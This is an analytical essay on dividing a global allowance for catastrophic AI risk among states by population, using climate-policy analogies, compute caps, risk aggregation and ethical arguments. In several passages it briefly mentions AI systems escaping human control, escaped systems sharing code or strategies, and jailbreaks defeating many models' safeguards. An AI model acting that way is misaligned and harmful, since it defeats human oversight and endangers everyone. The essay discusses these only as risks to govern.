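# Equal per-person national shares of a global allowance for catastrophic AI risk

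## What a global risk allowance is and who has proposed something like it

A global risk allowance is an upper limit on the total probability that developing artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe in a stated period. Governments that agreed on such a limit would also have to decide how much of it each state may use. One possible rule is to divide it by population, so a state with 3 per cent of the world's people would receive 3 per cent of the allowance. The rule comes from climate policy, where since about 1990 researchers, campaigners and some governments have argued that every person has an equal claim to the atmosphere's limited room for carbon dioxide. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable AI models, but those two countries hold only about a fifth of the world's population. Under this rule, most of the allowance would go to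 states whose companies create almost none of the risk.

The catastrophes include human extinction, the death of a large part of humanity, and a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. They could result from malice, for example if someone used a model to design a pathogen, or from malfunction, if a capable system pursued goals that its developers never intended. Estimates of the risk vary widely. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, many experts believe that the catastrophic risk over the next decade or two is at least 0.3 per cent, roughly the mortality risk that the United States faced from Covid-19. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a forecasting group, cited a chance of total catastrophe of about 15 per cent even if governments carried out his group's recommended plan.

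An allowance needs a time period as well as a probability. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per decade allows a total risk of about 1 in 100 over a century, while a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year allows nearly 1 in 10.

Nobody can directly measure such probabilities, so most proposals for limiting AI count compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) recommends this because inspectors can measure compute, for instance in operations per second, and because only a small number of companies have enough of it to build the most advanced systems. Compute is a rough proxy for risk, since two companies with the same number of chips can create very different amounts of danger. Researchers also dispute whether the dangers that different developers create can be meaningfully added up.

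### Caps, permits and three ways to hand them out

Pollution regulators already divide a limited total among companies. A regulator caps the amount that all polluters together may emit in a year and issues permits that add up to the cap. A company must hold a permit for each tonne it emits and pays a heavy penalty for any excess. Where permits are tradable, a company that can cut its emissions cheaply will do so and sell its spare permits to one that cannot. This arrangement, called cap-and-trade, is attractive because the total stays fixed whoever ends up with the permits. The European Union launched its carbon market in 2005. Regulators issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, but Joel Christoph (2026) reports in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47 per cent.

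Grandfathering gives companies their initial permits for free, in proportion to their past emissions. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) write the rule as A = γ × H, where A is the number of permits a company receives, H is its past emissions, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the regulator lowers over time. With γ at 0.9, a company that used to emit 100 tonnes receives 90 permits. Established firms like the rule and newcomers dislike it because a company with no past emissions receives no permits.

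An auction gives permits to the highest bidders and their value to whoever runs the sale. Many governments have still preferred to give permits away. Bornstein and Bedi note that the EU, China, California and South Korea all do so because companies facing a large bill may move to places with laxer rules.

An equal per-capita rule divides the allowance by population, regardless of past activity. If R is the total allowance, p the population of a state and P the population of the world, the state's share is R × p/P. *Equitable Atmosphere Declaration* (Rasmussen, 2025) states the moral premise that all people have equal rights to the Earth's atmosphere and equal responsibilities for it. Contraction and convergence is a compromise in which states begin with grandfathered shares and move to equal per-capita ones by an agreed date while the total shrinks.

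These methods can apply at different levels. A state could receive its share based on its population, then auction permits to companies on its territory or give them away to those it favours.

### The scheme, with an example

Under the scheme, states agree on a risk allowance, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance of a global catastrophe per decade, and each receives a national share in proportion to its population. Frontier developers, the organisations that build models at or near the highest current capability, may create only as much risk as their host state's holdings cover. A state whose developers create more risk than its share covers is a deficit state. It must either make them cut back or, where the rules permit transfers, obtain more allowance from a surplus state, which has more than its developers need. A surplus state might sell its unused share, lease it for a limited time, use it to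 attract developers, save it for a later period, cancel it permanently or leave it idle.

In this example, which covers the United States, China and India, the allowance is 100 units, each a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe. We assume that risk is proportional to computing power and that the world currently creates exactly 100 units. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States as of May 2025, so we attribute 75 units to American developers. The other risk figures in the table are assumptions, and the population figures are rounded.

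| | Share of world population | National share (units) | Risk created (units) | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 4 | 75 | −71 |
| China | 17% | 17 | 15 | +2 |
| India | 18% | 18 | 0 | +18 |
| All other states | 61% | 61 | 10 | +51 |

The United States has a shortfall of almost eighteen times its own share and would need every spare unit in the world to carry on as before. China, the other frontier country, has a small surplus because its population is so large. It would lose that surplus if states set the allowance at half of current risk, which would halve every national share. China would then hold 8.5 units against the 15 it needs, and India's surplus would drop to 9. Trading could not make up the difference, because the world would be creating 100 units of risk under an allowance of 50. Developers somewhere would have to eliminate the other 50.

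### Proposals that contain part of the scheme

Nobody appears to have published the scheme as a whole. Its parts can be found in separate proposals for tradable rights to create risk, caps on compute, and per-person shares in the climate debate.

The idea of a tradable right to create risk dates from 2016, when *Risk Contracts*, a post on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, proposed permits for extinction risk modeled on carbon permits. Its author expected readers to find the idea crazy. Under the proposal, someone could run an experiment that might destroy the world after buying enough of the risk budget. The seller would have to deduct an amount from the transfer to cover the chance that the buyer breaks the terms, and could not sell without enough budget to cover that chance. The author also considered AI systems that build their own successors. If each system passes on half of its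 risk budget, and each unit of safety work halves the risk that a successor goes wrong, then each generation needs one more unit of work than the last, and n generations need about n²/2 units in total.

In the comments, the author suggested an initial budget of 10⁻¹⁵ for each person alive in 2016, or about 7.4 in a million for the world's 7.4 billion people. The budget would be issued only once, and the author disagreed with a commenter who argued that it replenishes after people survive a danger. This total leaves almost no room for AI if the risk is as large as most people who worry about it believe. A risk of 0.3 per cent is about 400 times larger, and Kokotajlo's 15 per cent is about 20,000 times larger. The author conceded that the choice of budget was arbitrary, and thought that verifiable upper bounds on risk would be good enough, much as rocket engineers use failure rates to decide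 how many backup components to install. The proposal uses the right unit and gives each person an equal share, but it includes no role for states and no institution to issue or check the budgets.

A treaty can also cap risk without dividing the permitted risk among states. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* describes an agreement to pause AI once AI safety institutes determine that the risks have become unacceptable. States would not have quotas before that point or anything to trade afterwards.

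*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an undated web page from the Delegation Risk Framework, describes climate rules for dividing a total, including grandfathering, equal per-capita division, and contraction and convergence, and gives an AI counterpart for each. In the counterpart of the per-capita rule, the equal shares go to AI systems. This changes the rule considerably, because an operator could enlarge its total budget by running more systems, whereas a state cannot easily produce more citizens to raise its quota. The page's practical advice also concerns single organisations, which would limit their own risk to a sum of money per month.

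Christoph's article, published by the World Economic Forum, describes a scheme closer to one a regulator could run. The regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them in a given period, and require developers to hold permits in units of compute. Independent evaluations would then set a multiplier for each developer. For illustration, a run of 100 compute units would need 80 permits with a multiplier of 0.8 and 150 with a multiplier of 1.5. Because the cap applies to compute weighted by risk, it is closer to a risk allowance than a plain count of chips. Christoph does not convert permits into a probability of catastrophe, and acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm and that developers might split up their runs to stay below the threshold.

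Countries without frontier developers would benefit from Christoph's scheme through the auction revenue, which could pay for auditors, evaluation facilities and other safety-related public goods. But they would own no permits to sell, hold back or bargain with, and how much money they received would depend on whoever controlled the auction.

Bornstein and Bedi instead want companies to use energy and chips more efficiently, so that smaller firms and universities can compete. Their allowances cover only inference, the running of finished models for users. They leave out training because they fear that capping it would damage research. Companies would receive free allowances according to the formula A = O × B × C, where O is the computation a company performs, B is a benchmark for the power an efficient company needs per operation, and C is an adjustment for individual cases. The system does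 not guarantee a fixed total, because O has no upper limit and the number of allowances can grow with the industry unless B falls just as fast.

Their mathematical model is more useful here than their allocation rule. A company chooses how many operations, x, to perform. More operations make its models better, with errors shrinking as 1/xᵏ, but each operation costs a. The best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If each operation also uses up allowances with a market price of b, the best choice falls to x = (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, use falls from 10 to about 7.1. The number of free allowances the company received is in neither formula, so it affects only how many allowances the company buys or sells.

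If the same were true of states, a switch from grandfathered to equal per-capita shares would leave AI development where it is and change only who pays whom. It holds in the model because each company treats the permit price and its own allocation as fixed. The allocation isn't fixed under Bornstein and Bedi's benchmark, because a company that computes more receives more allowances. The price might not be fixed for states, since a government with a large enough share could raise it by refusing to sell.

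More recently, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies disclose how they use their chips, have an independent auditor verify the figures, and shift chips away from research that makes models more capable. They estimate that a cap of 15 per cent on such research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by a year. Such a cap works much like grandfathering, because the company with the most chips keeps the largest research budget. The proposal includes no tradable permits and gives nothing to states without developers.

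Larsen and Dean had earlier worked with four colleagues, including Kokotajlo, on a much larger plan in which whole countries accept caps. The AI Futures Project published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario the group recommends. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, and delay it until 2040. Participating countries confine AI-driven industry to monitored zones and let their production of robots and compute grow no more than fourfold a year. According to figures quoted in a LessWrong review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, the United States in 2032 has a cap of 80 million robots and of computing power equal to 5 billion H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, and robot permits cost around $200,000 each. At that price, 80 million permits would be worth $16 trillion. The American government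 would pass most of the permit fees on to its citizens, according to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*.

Sums this large make the division of the caps between countries important, but Plan A has no formula for it. The LessWrong reviewer expects this to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. The reviewer thinks an equal per-capita limit would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to caps based on how many robots each country already has. Even the per-capita limit would let China have about four times as many robots as the United States, because it has about four times as many people.

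States outside the two leading powers have a minor part in the plan. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes them as observers with barely a vote, who follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI models and a share of the wealth. It calls including them "a nice gesture" and not strictly necessary. A critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements between governments apart from bargaining power. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, still thought it had chosen well, and would gladly adopt a better arrangement if someone proposed one that worked.

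## Whether AI risk can be divided like room for carbon in the atmosphere

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whether it comes from a power station in Ohio or one in Bihar, so a permit can pass from one country to another without changing the total effect on the climate. Pierrehumbert, in *Cumulative Carbon and Just Allocation of the Global Carbon Commons*, explains why tonnes can be added up. As emissions accumulate, the oceans take up a smaller fraction of them, so more of each new tonne stays in the air. But each addition to the air traps a little less heat than the one before. The two effects nearly cancel, so warming is almost proportional to the total carbon people have emitted. On Pierrehumbert's figures, a trillion tonnes of carbon gives an even chance of at least 2°C of warming, so each billion tonnes adds about 0.002°C.

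The timing of carbon emissions hardly affects the long-run temperature, which would be almost the same if people released the whole amount in a single year. The warming lasts for about a thousand years after emissions stop. A regulator can keep a running total of each state's emissions, in tonnes, based on the fuel the state burns.

Like carbon emissions, an AI catastrophe would harm people everywhere, regardless of where the developer was based. The comparison is weaker in other respects because a unit of AI development has no standard effect. Banerjee and Raju (2026), who propose a system for monitoring AI risk called *CENTRY*, note that the same AI system can be riskier in some operating conditions than in others. The risk also depends on when the work happens and on what other developers are doing.

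### Adding up the risks from several developers

Suppose two developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a global catastrophe in a decade. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99 per cent. If a shared hidden flaw means that either both fail or neither does, the combined chance is 1 per cent. If the two failures could never happen together, it is exactly 2 per cent, the most that two 1 per cent risks can produce. The combined chance can exceed 2 per cent only if one developer's presence changes the other's risk. For example, if competition leads both to cut their testing and each risk rises to 1.5 per cent, the combined chance for independent failures is 2.98 per cent.

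For any number of developers, the total risk is likewise at least as large as the largest individual risk and no larger than the sum. A regulator who adds up the developers' figures will therefore never understate the total, provided that each figure includes the effects of competition. But the sum can overstate the total: if ten developers share a flaw that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, adding their figures gives 10 per cent, though the total risk is only 1 per cent.

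The overlap could be large. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven AI safety techniques with seven ways they might fail, and tentatively concludes that many of the failures are common to several techniques. In the paper's example, ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they were perfectly correlated. Correlation among safeguards therefore makes each developer more dangerous, but when failures are correlated across developers, their combined risk is less than the sum of their individual risks.

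Some threats could affect the whole industry at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI, lists attacks that corrupt every developer's training data, "jailbreaks" that defeat the safeguards of many models, and flaws in software protocols that nearly all AI agents use. For agents that run on the same base model, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the correlation between failures near one and gives no credit for diversification. This rule makes sense for financial losses, which add up when several agents fail together, but human extinction can happen only once, so a second simultaneous failure would add no further harm.

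Overlap also makes it hard to assign risk to individual developers. If two developers share one flaw, closing either leaves the total risk at 1 per cent, so each can argue that it contributes nothing. A regulator could assign half the risk to each, but if one then closed, the other's share would double although it had changed nothing. Carbon accounts don't have this problem, since a factory's emissions don't depend on whether the factory next door stays open. Banerjee and Raju face a similar difficulty when they divide a single AI system's risk among data, hardware and models. They treat the sum as an approximation because the parts interact.

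Competition could matter even more than correlation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that choose how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. A company that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all of them. In the main version of the model, two competing companies create a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe and three create a 75 per cent risk. Adding a company does not change the industry's total danger at a given speed, so the whole increase comes from faster racing. A common limit on the speed of research reduces the risk to 6 per cent.

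These percentages are illustrations. Gan takes the 75 per cent figure from the AI Futures Project as an assumption, and sets the strength of competition so that three companies race at the assumed speed. If the starting risk is 25 per cent instead, the common limit still reduces it substantially, to 3.8 per cent. The model also suggests that the benefit of holding back depends on what rivals do. If only one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common limit, the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction from a limit that binds all three. A binding risk allowance would partly solve this problem, because developers would have to obtain more allowance before they could speed up in response to a rival.

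### Whether a survived risk uses up the budget

The 2016 LessWrong proposal for tradable extinction-risk permits treated risk as something people use up permanently. A commenter objected with the example of someone who plans to drive to the cinema on Friday and accepts, say, a 1 in 10 million chance of dying. On Thursday, that risk is a real downside. By Saturday, the person is safely home, has lost nothing, and can decide afresh how much risk to take.

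The same commenter argued that the proposal added probabilities when it should have compounded them. In Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, each pull of the trigger carries a 1 in 6 chance of death if the cylinder is spun first. Adding the risks of seven such pulls would use up 7/6 of a person's entire budget, but the true chance of death is 1 − (5/6)⁷, or about 72 per cent. The same seven pulls would therefore use more of the budget if they were counted as separate events than if they were counted as one.

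The author replied that the difference between adding and compounding risks is negligible when the probabilities are small. This is correct for the tiny budgets in the proposal. Seven independent risks of 1 in 1,000 add up to 0.7 per cent and compound to 0.698 per cent. The reply is weak if AI is as dangerous as some forecasters believe. Three developers with independent risks of 25 per cent each have a combined risk of 58 per cent, while adding the risks gives 75 per cent.

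Measuring risk as hazard instead of probability solves this part of the dispute. Gan uses hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 1 per cent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, or a probability of about 11 per cent. Each pull in Russian roulette has a hazard of −ln(5/6), about 0.18. Seven pulls add up to 1.28, or a probability of 72 per cent, regardless of how the pulls are grouped. If states issued shares in units of hazard, independent risks would add up exactly.

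The choice of unit does not determine whether the budget refills. According to the post's author, people use up budget in proportion to the fraction of possible futures they ruin, even if they live in one that survives. The commenter counted only the risks still ahead. Both methods are useful. A government planning for the whole century has to include the risk of every decade, because it cannot know in advance which ones people will survive. A government that has reached 2036 safely no longer has to count the risk of the previous decade. An allowance for a stated period refills when the next period begins, so the people who set it must decide how much risk they will accept over many periods.

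Governments get no such fresh start with carbon dioxide, because much of what was emitted in the 1990s is still in the air. Methane is a closer match for AI risk because it lasts only about twelve years in the atmosphere. Pierrehumbert thinks the common practice of converting methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide badly misleads policymakers.

Some AI risk does persist, though. Gan distinguishes the danger of training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, from the danger of keeping a model in use, which continues month after month. In Gan's main calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage of development to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the climb in capability, which takes only about the last three months of an 18-month race. The same amount of computing can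 therefore be much more dangerous in one year than in another, which complicates any rule that lets states save shares for later.

### Measuring the risk

A regulator would need estimates of risk before charging developers for it, and experts' estimates differ widely. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in three rounds in late 2025. The survey covered 24 types of risk. For each one they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. The highest level covered catastrophic outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts' average estimate of the chance of such an outcome from dangerous AI capabilities was 21.5 per cent. They put the chance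 at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks.

The probabilities of those 18 risks add up to at least 180 per cent, so the risks cannot all be mutually exclusive. If each had a probability of 10 per cent and was independent of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. If they overlapped almost completely, that chance might be little more than 20 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. They found the sharpest disagreement over how likely the worst outcomes are.

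Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because one tournament counted an event as a catastrophe only if it killed at least 800 million people. The experts in the survey were also specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than other people and have no record of accurate forecasting. The gap matters for an allowance of 1 in 1,000, because a risk of 0.01 per cent would use a tenth of it and a risk of 21.5 per cent would be 215 times as large.

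Experience would do little to show whether states had kept to the allowance. If they agreed to a 1 in 1,000 risk per decade and actually ran a risk of 1 in 100, the decade would still end without a catastrophe 99 times out of 100.

Developers would also have a reason to report low figures. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider current risk estimates highly unreliable and warn that limits on estimated risk could encourage artificially low estimates. They recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to help decide which capabilities are too dangerous, since capabilities are easier to test.

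The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes placing several outside assessors inside each company, with the same access as employees. The government would average their risk estimates and could, for example, forbid a company to create more than a 1 per cent existential risk per month. In the project's example, three companies together create a risk of around 40 per cent, or roughly 1 per cent per company per month. That total is 400 times an allowance of 1 in 1,000. The project considers such a cap the best form of regulation in principle, but expects companies to press the assessors for low figures and doubts that institutions can easily resist.

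National shares would also give governments a stake in the risk estimates. A state whose companies exceeded its share would have to buy less allowance if assessors gave those companies lower risk scores, and states with allowance to sell would profit if the scores were higher.

A regulator could avoid the need for exact figures by charging each developer for the highest risk consistent with the evidence. Developers would then have to produce evidence to lower their charge, and the sum of these upper bounds would cover the total risk even if the failures were correlated. The 2016 proposal relied on bounds of this kind. In reply, another commenter cited Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed although its models showed little risk, and added that people who trust a risk calculation often take more of the risks it leaves out.

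A very low failure rate is hard to prove without many trials. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) cites the American aviation standard, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aircraft engineers can test parts repeatedly and study a long record of flights. By a standard rule in statistics, it takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. Nobody can run such trials on a new superhuman AI system, because a single failure could destroy the world.

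Campos and colleagues would instead have developers identify the steps that could lead to harm, then set test scores that trigger specific safeguards. This is practical, but it would miss any path to disaster that developers did not foresee. An honest upper bound on a frontier developer's risk might be so high that the developer could not operate under a strict allowance.

### Compute as the unit

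Compute is much easier to count. Christoph notes that cloud companies already log and bill for its use by the hour for each chip. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), regulators can also measure it before a model is finished, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable and potentially more dangerous. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an AI system needs certain abilities to escape human control, and that more compute can increase the damage it does afterwards.

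These arguments support using compute to choose which models to inspect. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends compute for that purpose as an imperfect tool that is still among the best available. Koessler and colleagues likewise accept it only as a first filter. A unit for national shares must meet a stricter standard. If India sells 10 units of compute to the United States and the total risk is to stay the same, those units must be equally dangerous in both countries, and a general tendency for larger models to be riskier is far from enough to ensure that.

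Better algorithms would increase what a unit of compute can do. If they halved the compute needed for a given capability every year, then after five years a fixed cap would permit capabilities that would have required 32 times as much compute at the start. Regulators would have to halve the cap every year to hold capabilities steady. The link between compute and capability could also change altogether, since *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) points out that the "scaling laws" describing it are observed patterns. Experts also disagree about whether to count only the compute for a model's initial training or also the compute for later improvements and for running it.

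A compute cap can even penalise caution. The AI Futures Project wants companies to have a reason to choose safer algorithms that are ten times less efficient. If shares were measured only in compute, a company that made this choice would need ten times as many shares to do the same work. Compute used for safety research or for monitoring AI systems would also use up shares, although its purpose is to reduce risk.

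Counting all computing toward a country's share would stop developers from splitting their training runs to stay under a threshold, but regulators would then have to count weather forecasts and medical research too, or decide which uses to exempt.

Christoph's risk multiplier would correct some of these errors. An evaluator could assign a low multiplier to the safer algorithm and a high one to a careless developer. But the multiplier is a risk estimate, so companies would pressure the evaluators who set it. Christoph replies that bank regulators face the same trade-offs when they require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, and that an imperfect price is better than none. The two multipliers in Christoph's illustration differ by less than a factor of two, while estimates of AI risk differ by factors of hundreds. A narrow range would miss most of the variation in risk, but it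 would limit cheating, because a company that tricked its evaluators into assigning the lower multiplier would still need permits for 80 per cent of its compute.

### Judging risk against competitors

Another advantage of counting compute is that one developer's total does not depend on anyone else's. By contrast, some companies' safety policies refer to their marginal risk relative to competitors, meaning the risk they add to what rivals' models already create. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found such references from at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Under such a policy, a company may be able to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones.

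There is some logic to loosening safeguards when a rival's are weaker. If a terrorist can already get help from an unsafe model, strict safeguards on a second model may prevent little harm. OpenAI's framework also requires the company to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Williams and colleagues reply that the total risk stays the same only under conditions that often don't hold. The terrorist would have to know about the unsafe model, find it easy to switch to, and gain nothing from using both. Accidents become more likely as more people use poorly protected models. Two models that each carry a 1 per cent risk of loss of control could double the danger, and escaped systems might exchange code or strategies. Companies also know too little about their competitors' safeguards to judge whether those are weaker than their own.

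Risk could increase greatly even if each developer accurately judges its own contribution to be small. If ten developers each add 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, and each measures its contribution against the current level, the total rises by about 1 percentage point a year, which is ten times an allowance of 1 in 1,000. There is also a danger of a race to the bottom, because the least careful company sets the standard for the others.

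A fixed allowance would stop this accumulation only if regulators counted each developer's whole risk against it. If they counted only marginal risk, two developers with the same flaw could each claim to add none. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law, in which a worker is exposed to asbestos at five mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine can argue that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure there, but courts in some places would hold every mine liable. The equivalent rule for AI would count a shared risk in full against every developer responsible for it. This would overstate the total, but no developer could escape responsibility by pointing to the others.

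### What the states would be sharing

Pierrehumbert calls the remaining room for emissions the Carbon Commons. In economics, a commons is a resource that is hard to keep people away from and that each user depletes, such as fish in the ocean. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues contrast a commons with a public good, which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Their examples of public goods include a stable climate and a low risk of world war, and they argue that AI safety may be one too. Kenya's safety from an AI catastrophe does not make Peru less safe.

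A risk allowance divides up permission to make everyone less safe, rather than room for carbon in the atmosphere. This permission is scarce only if governments agree on a cap. Without a cap, one company's risk-taking does not reduce how much risk others can take.

The atmosphere's limit also depends partly on choice, although it looks more solid. Pierrehumbert says that governments must negotiate how much warming to tolerate. Physics then determines roughly how much carbon they can emit. Emissions must eventually fall almost to zero, whereas people could take a sustainable catch of fish forever.

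With AI, governments would have to negotiate what probability of catastrophe is tolerable, and they could not use a physical law to calculate how many training runs that probability allows. Campos and colleagues define this tolerance as the total risk that society is willing to accept, and think regulators should set it through a democratically legitimate process. Koessler and colleagues add that the choice requires weighing possible benefits, the cost of safeguards and uncertainty about them. Agreeing on a limit would not settle whether people have equal moral claims to shares of it.

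AI risk resembles carbon in that the harm could reach the whole world and a fixed total is useful. Regulators can also add risks together, cautiously, if they use upper bounds that allow for competition. But AI has no equivalent of the tonne, a unit with the same effect for every developer and at every date. A national share would therefore make more sense as a temporary right to use risk-weighted compute than as permanent ownership of part of the allowed probability of catastrophe. Regulators would need to recalculate how much compute the share covers after every transfer. Under Christoph's illustrative multipliers, 80 permits would cover 100 units of compute at the safer developer and only 53 at the riskier one.

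## Why each person might have an equal claim, and the objections

The case for equal shares of the atmosphere began partly as a dispute over how to count each country's emissions. Around 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, ranked India as the world's fifth-largest source of greenhouse gases. Agarwal and Narain (1991), in *Global Warming in an Unequal World*, replied that the institute got this result by crediting rich countries with most of nature's capacity to remove these gases from the air.

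At the time, people released about 31,100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and oceans, plants and soils absorbed about 17,500 million. The institute in effect grandfathered this natural absorption, crediting each country with a share in proportion to its emissions. The United States got credit for 2,519 million tonnes and India for 604 million, although India had 3.4 times as many people. Agarwal and Narain instead divided the same total by population. India, with 16.2 per cent of the world's people, would have a share of about 2,800 million tonnes, well over twice its emissions. The United States would have about 830 million, less than a fifth of its emissions. After they traded the spare shares to the countries that needed them, India and China dropped out of the fifteen largest net emitters.

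### The argument for equal emission rights

The reasoning behind this calculation has three premises: the capacity to absorb carbon belongs to humanity in common, all human beings count equally, and nobody has a better claim to the capacity than anyone else. Everyone should therefore have an equal share of it.

Common ownership is the premise that critics can most easily deny. *The missing key*, an India Environment Portal opinion piece on the Kyoto climate talks, states it only as a condition: if every human being owns the atmosphere, a few people are using it up at the expense of the rest. Critics could answer that nobody owns the atmosphere. Equal shares might still be justified, because some libertarians, following John Locke, hold that people may use an unowned resource only if they leave an equal share for everyone else.

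Few people would deny that everyone counts equally, but this alone does not entitle everyone to equal amounts. A doctor who cares equally about two patients will give more medicine to the sicker one. The argument for equal shares also needs the premise that no one has a better claim than anyone else. Mathie (2022), in *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims*, reports that the philosopher Peter Singer considers equal claims to the atmosphere self-evidently fair, at least as a starting point. Another philosopher, Steve Vanderheiden, calls the case "largely negative" because it rests on finding no good reason for unequal shares. Mathie defends equal shares against one line of attack, but doubts that Vanderheiden has justified them more deeply than those who think the rule is obvious.

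Other arguments for equal shares do not depend on who owns the air. A utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare, can argue that a person's first tonne of emissions, which may heat a home, does more good than the hundredth, which may heat a swimming pool. If nobody knows exactly who would benefit most from extra permits, an equal division is a reasonable guess. John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society, also supports equal shares, because a cautious person would avoid any rule that might leave them with less. Similarly, if the person who cuts a cake chooses last, they have a reason to cut equal slices. These arguments are good when people know little about their differences, but weaken as people learn more.

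### Applying it to AI risk

Oceans and forests absorb carbon whether or not governments agree on anything, but no natural process makes the first few units of AI risk harmless. Nature also does not absorb CFCs, the refrigerant chemicals that damage the ozone layer, so Agarwal and Narain gave no country a share for them and suggested banning their production everywhere. By the same reasoning, nobody should receive a permit to create catastrophic AI risk.

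That may be too strict. Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, notes that the atmosphere can take some CFCs without serious damage to the ozone layer, and he counts this capacity as a shared resource. Carbon budgets also permit some danger, and Caney notes that it is partly an ethical question whether an even chance of exceeding 2°C of warming is too high. If people may accept some climate risk for cheap energy, they may accept some AI risk for better medicine.

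A better argument for equal shares of AI risk is that developers use up other people's safety. Each person has a strong claim to their own life, and it is clearer than their claim to the air. A 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction puts a 1 in 1,000 chance of death on each of the world's 8.2 billion people. If everyone has the same amount at stake, everyone can demand the same return. The stakes aren't quite equal, because a child would lose more years of life than an 80-year-old, but they are much closer to equal than people's carbon emissions are.

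The argument that nobody has a better claim than anyone else is harder to apply to AI risk than to the atmosphere. Nobody made the atmosphere, but companies have spent enormous sums building AI models and could argue that this entitles them to more of the allowance. However, a company that builds a dam can claim the electricity without gaining a right to endanger the town downstream. Investment in AI likewise supports a claim to the profits more than a claim to impose risk.

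The utilitarian argument changes most in the move from carbon to AI. Each extra carbon permit brings a smaller benefit than the last, but the first few units of AI allowance could be useless. A country with 0.1 per cent of the world's people would hold 0.1 of the 100 units in the earlier example, while China's developers need 15. Such small shares are useful for frontier development only when combined. Equal division therefore makes sense on utilitarian grounds mainly because holders could sell their shares, and an extra $50 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

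### Permission, protection and benefits

People could have equal permission to create risk, equal protection from it, or equal benefits from it. The climate debate often treats these as the same, but with AI, people could have one without the others.

For extinction, protection depends on the size of the global allowance, not on how governments divide it. In the earlier example, India holds 18 of the 100 units and has no frontier developer. If it sells all 18 to the United States, people in India face a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction, as does everyone else. Everyone would face the same chance if the United States had held those units from the start, or if one company had been given all 100.

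Equal exposure therefore does not imply equal permits. Passengers on an aeroplane share the danger of a crash, but this gives none of them a right to an equal turn at the controls. It is a much better reason to give them all a say in whether the plane takes off in a storm. An abstract published by the Carnegie Council (2007) similarly argues that if people have a human right to an adequate environment, recognising a human right to pollute would be a mistake. A right to safety from AI catastrophes would support a low limit on risk, or a ban, more directly than it would support a right to create a share of that risk.

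Protection would be less equal in a catastrophe that some people survived. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, countries with few hospitals or little vaccine production would probably lose a larger part of their population. Equal protection would then require helping those countries as well as limiting the risk. An equal division of permits would provide that help only if those countries sold permits and spent the money on protecting their people.

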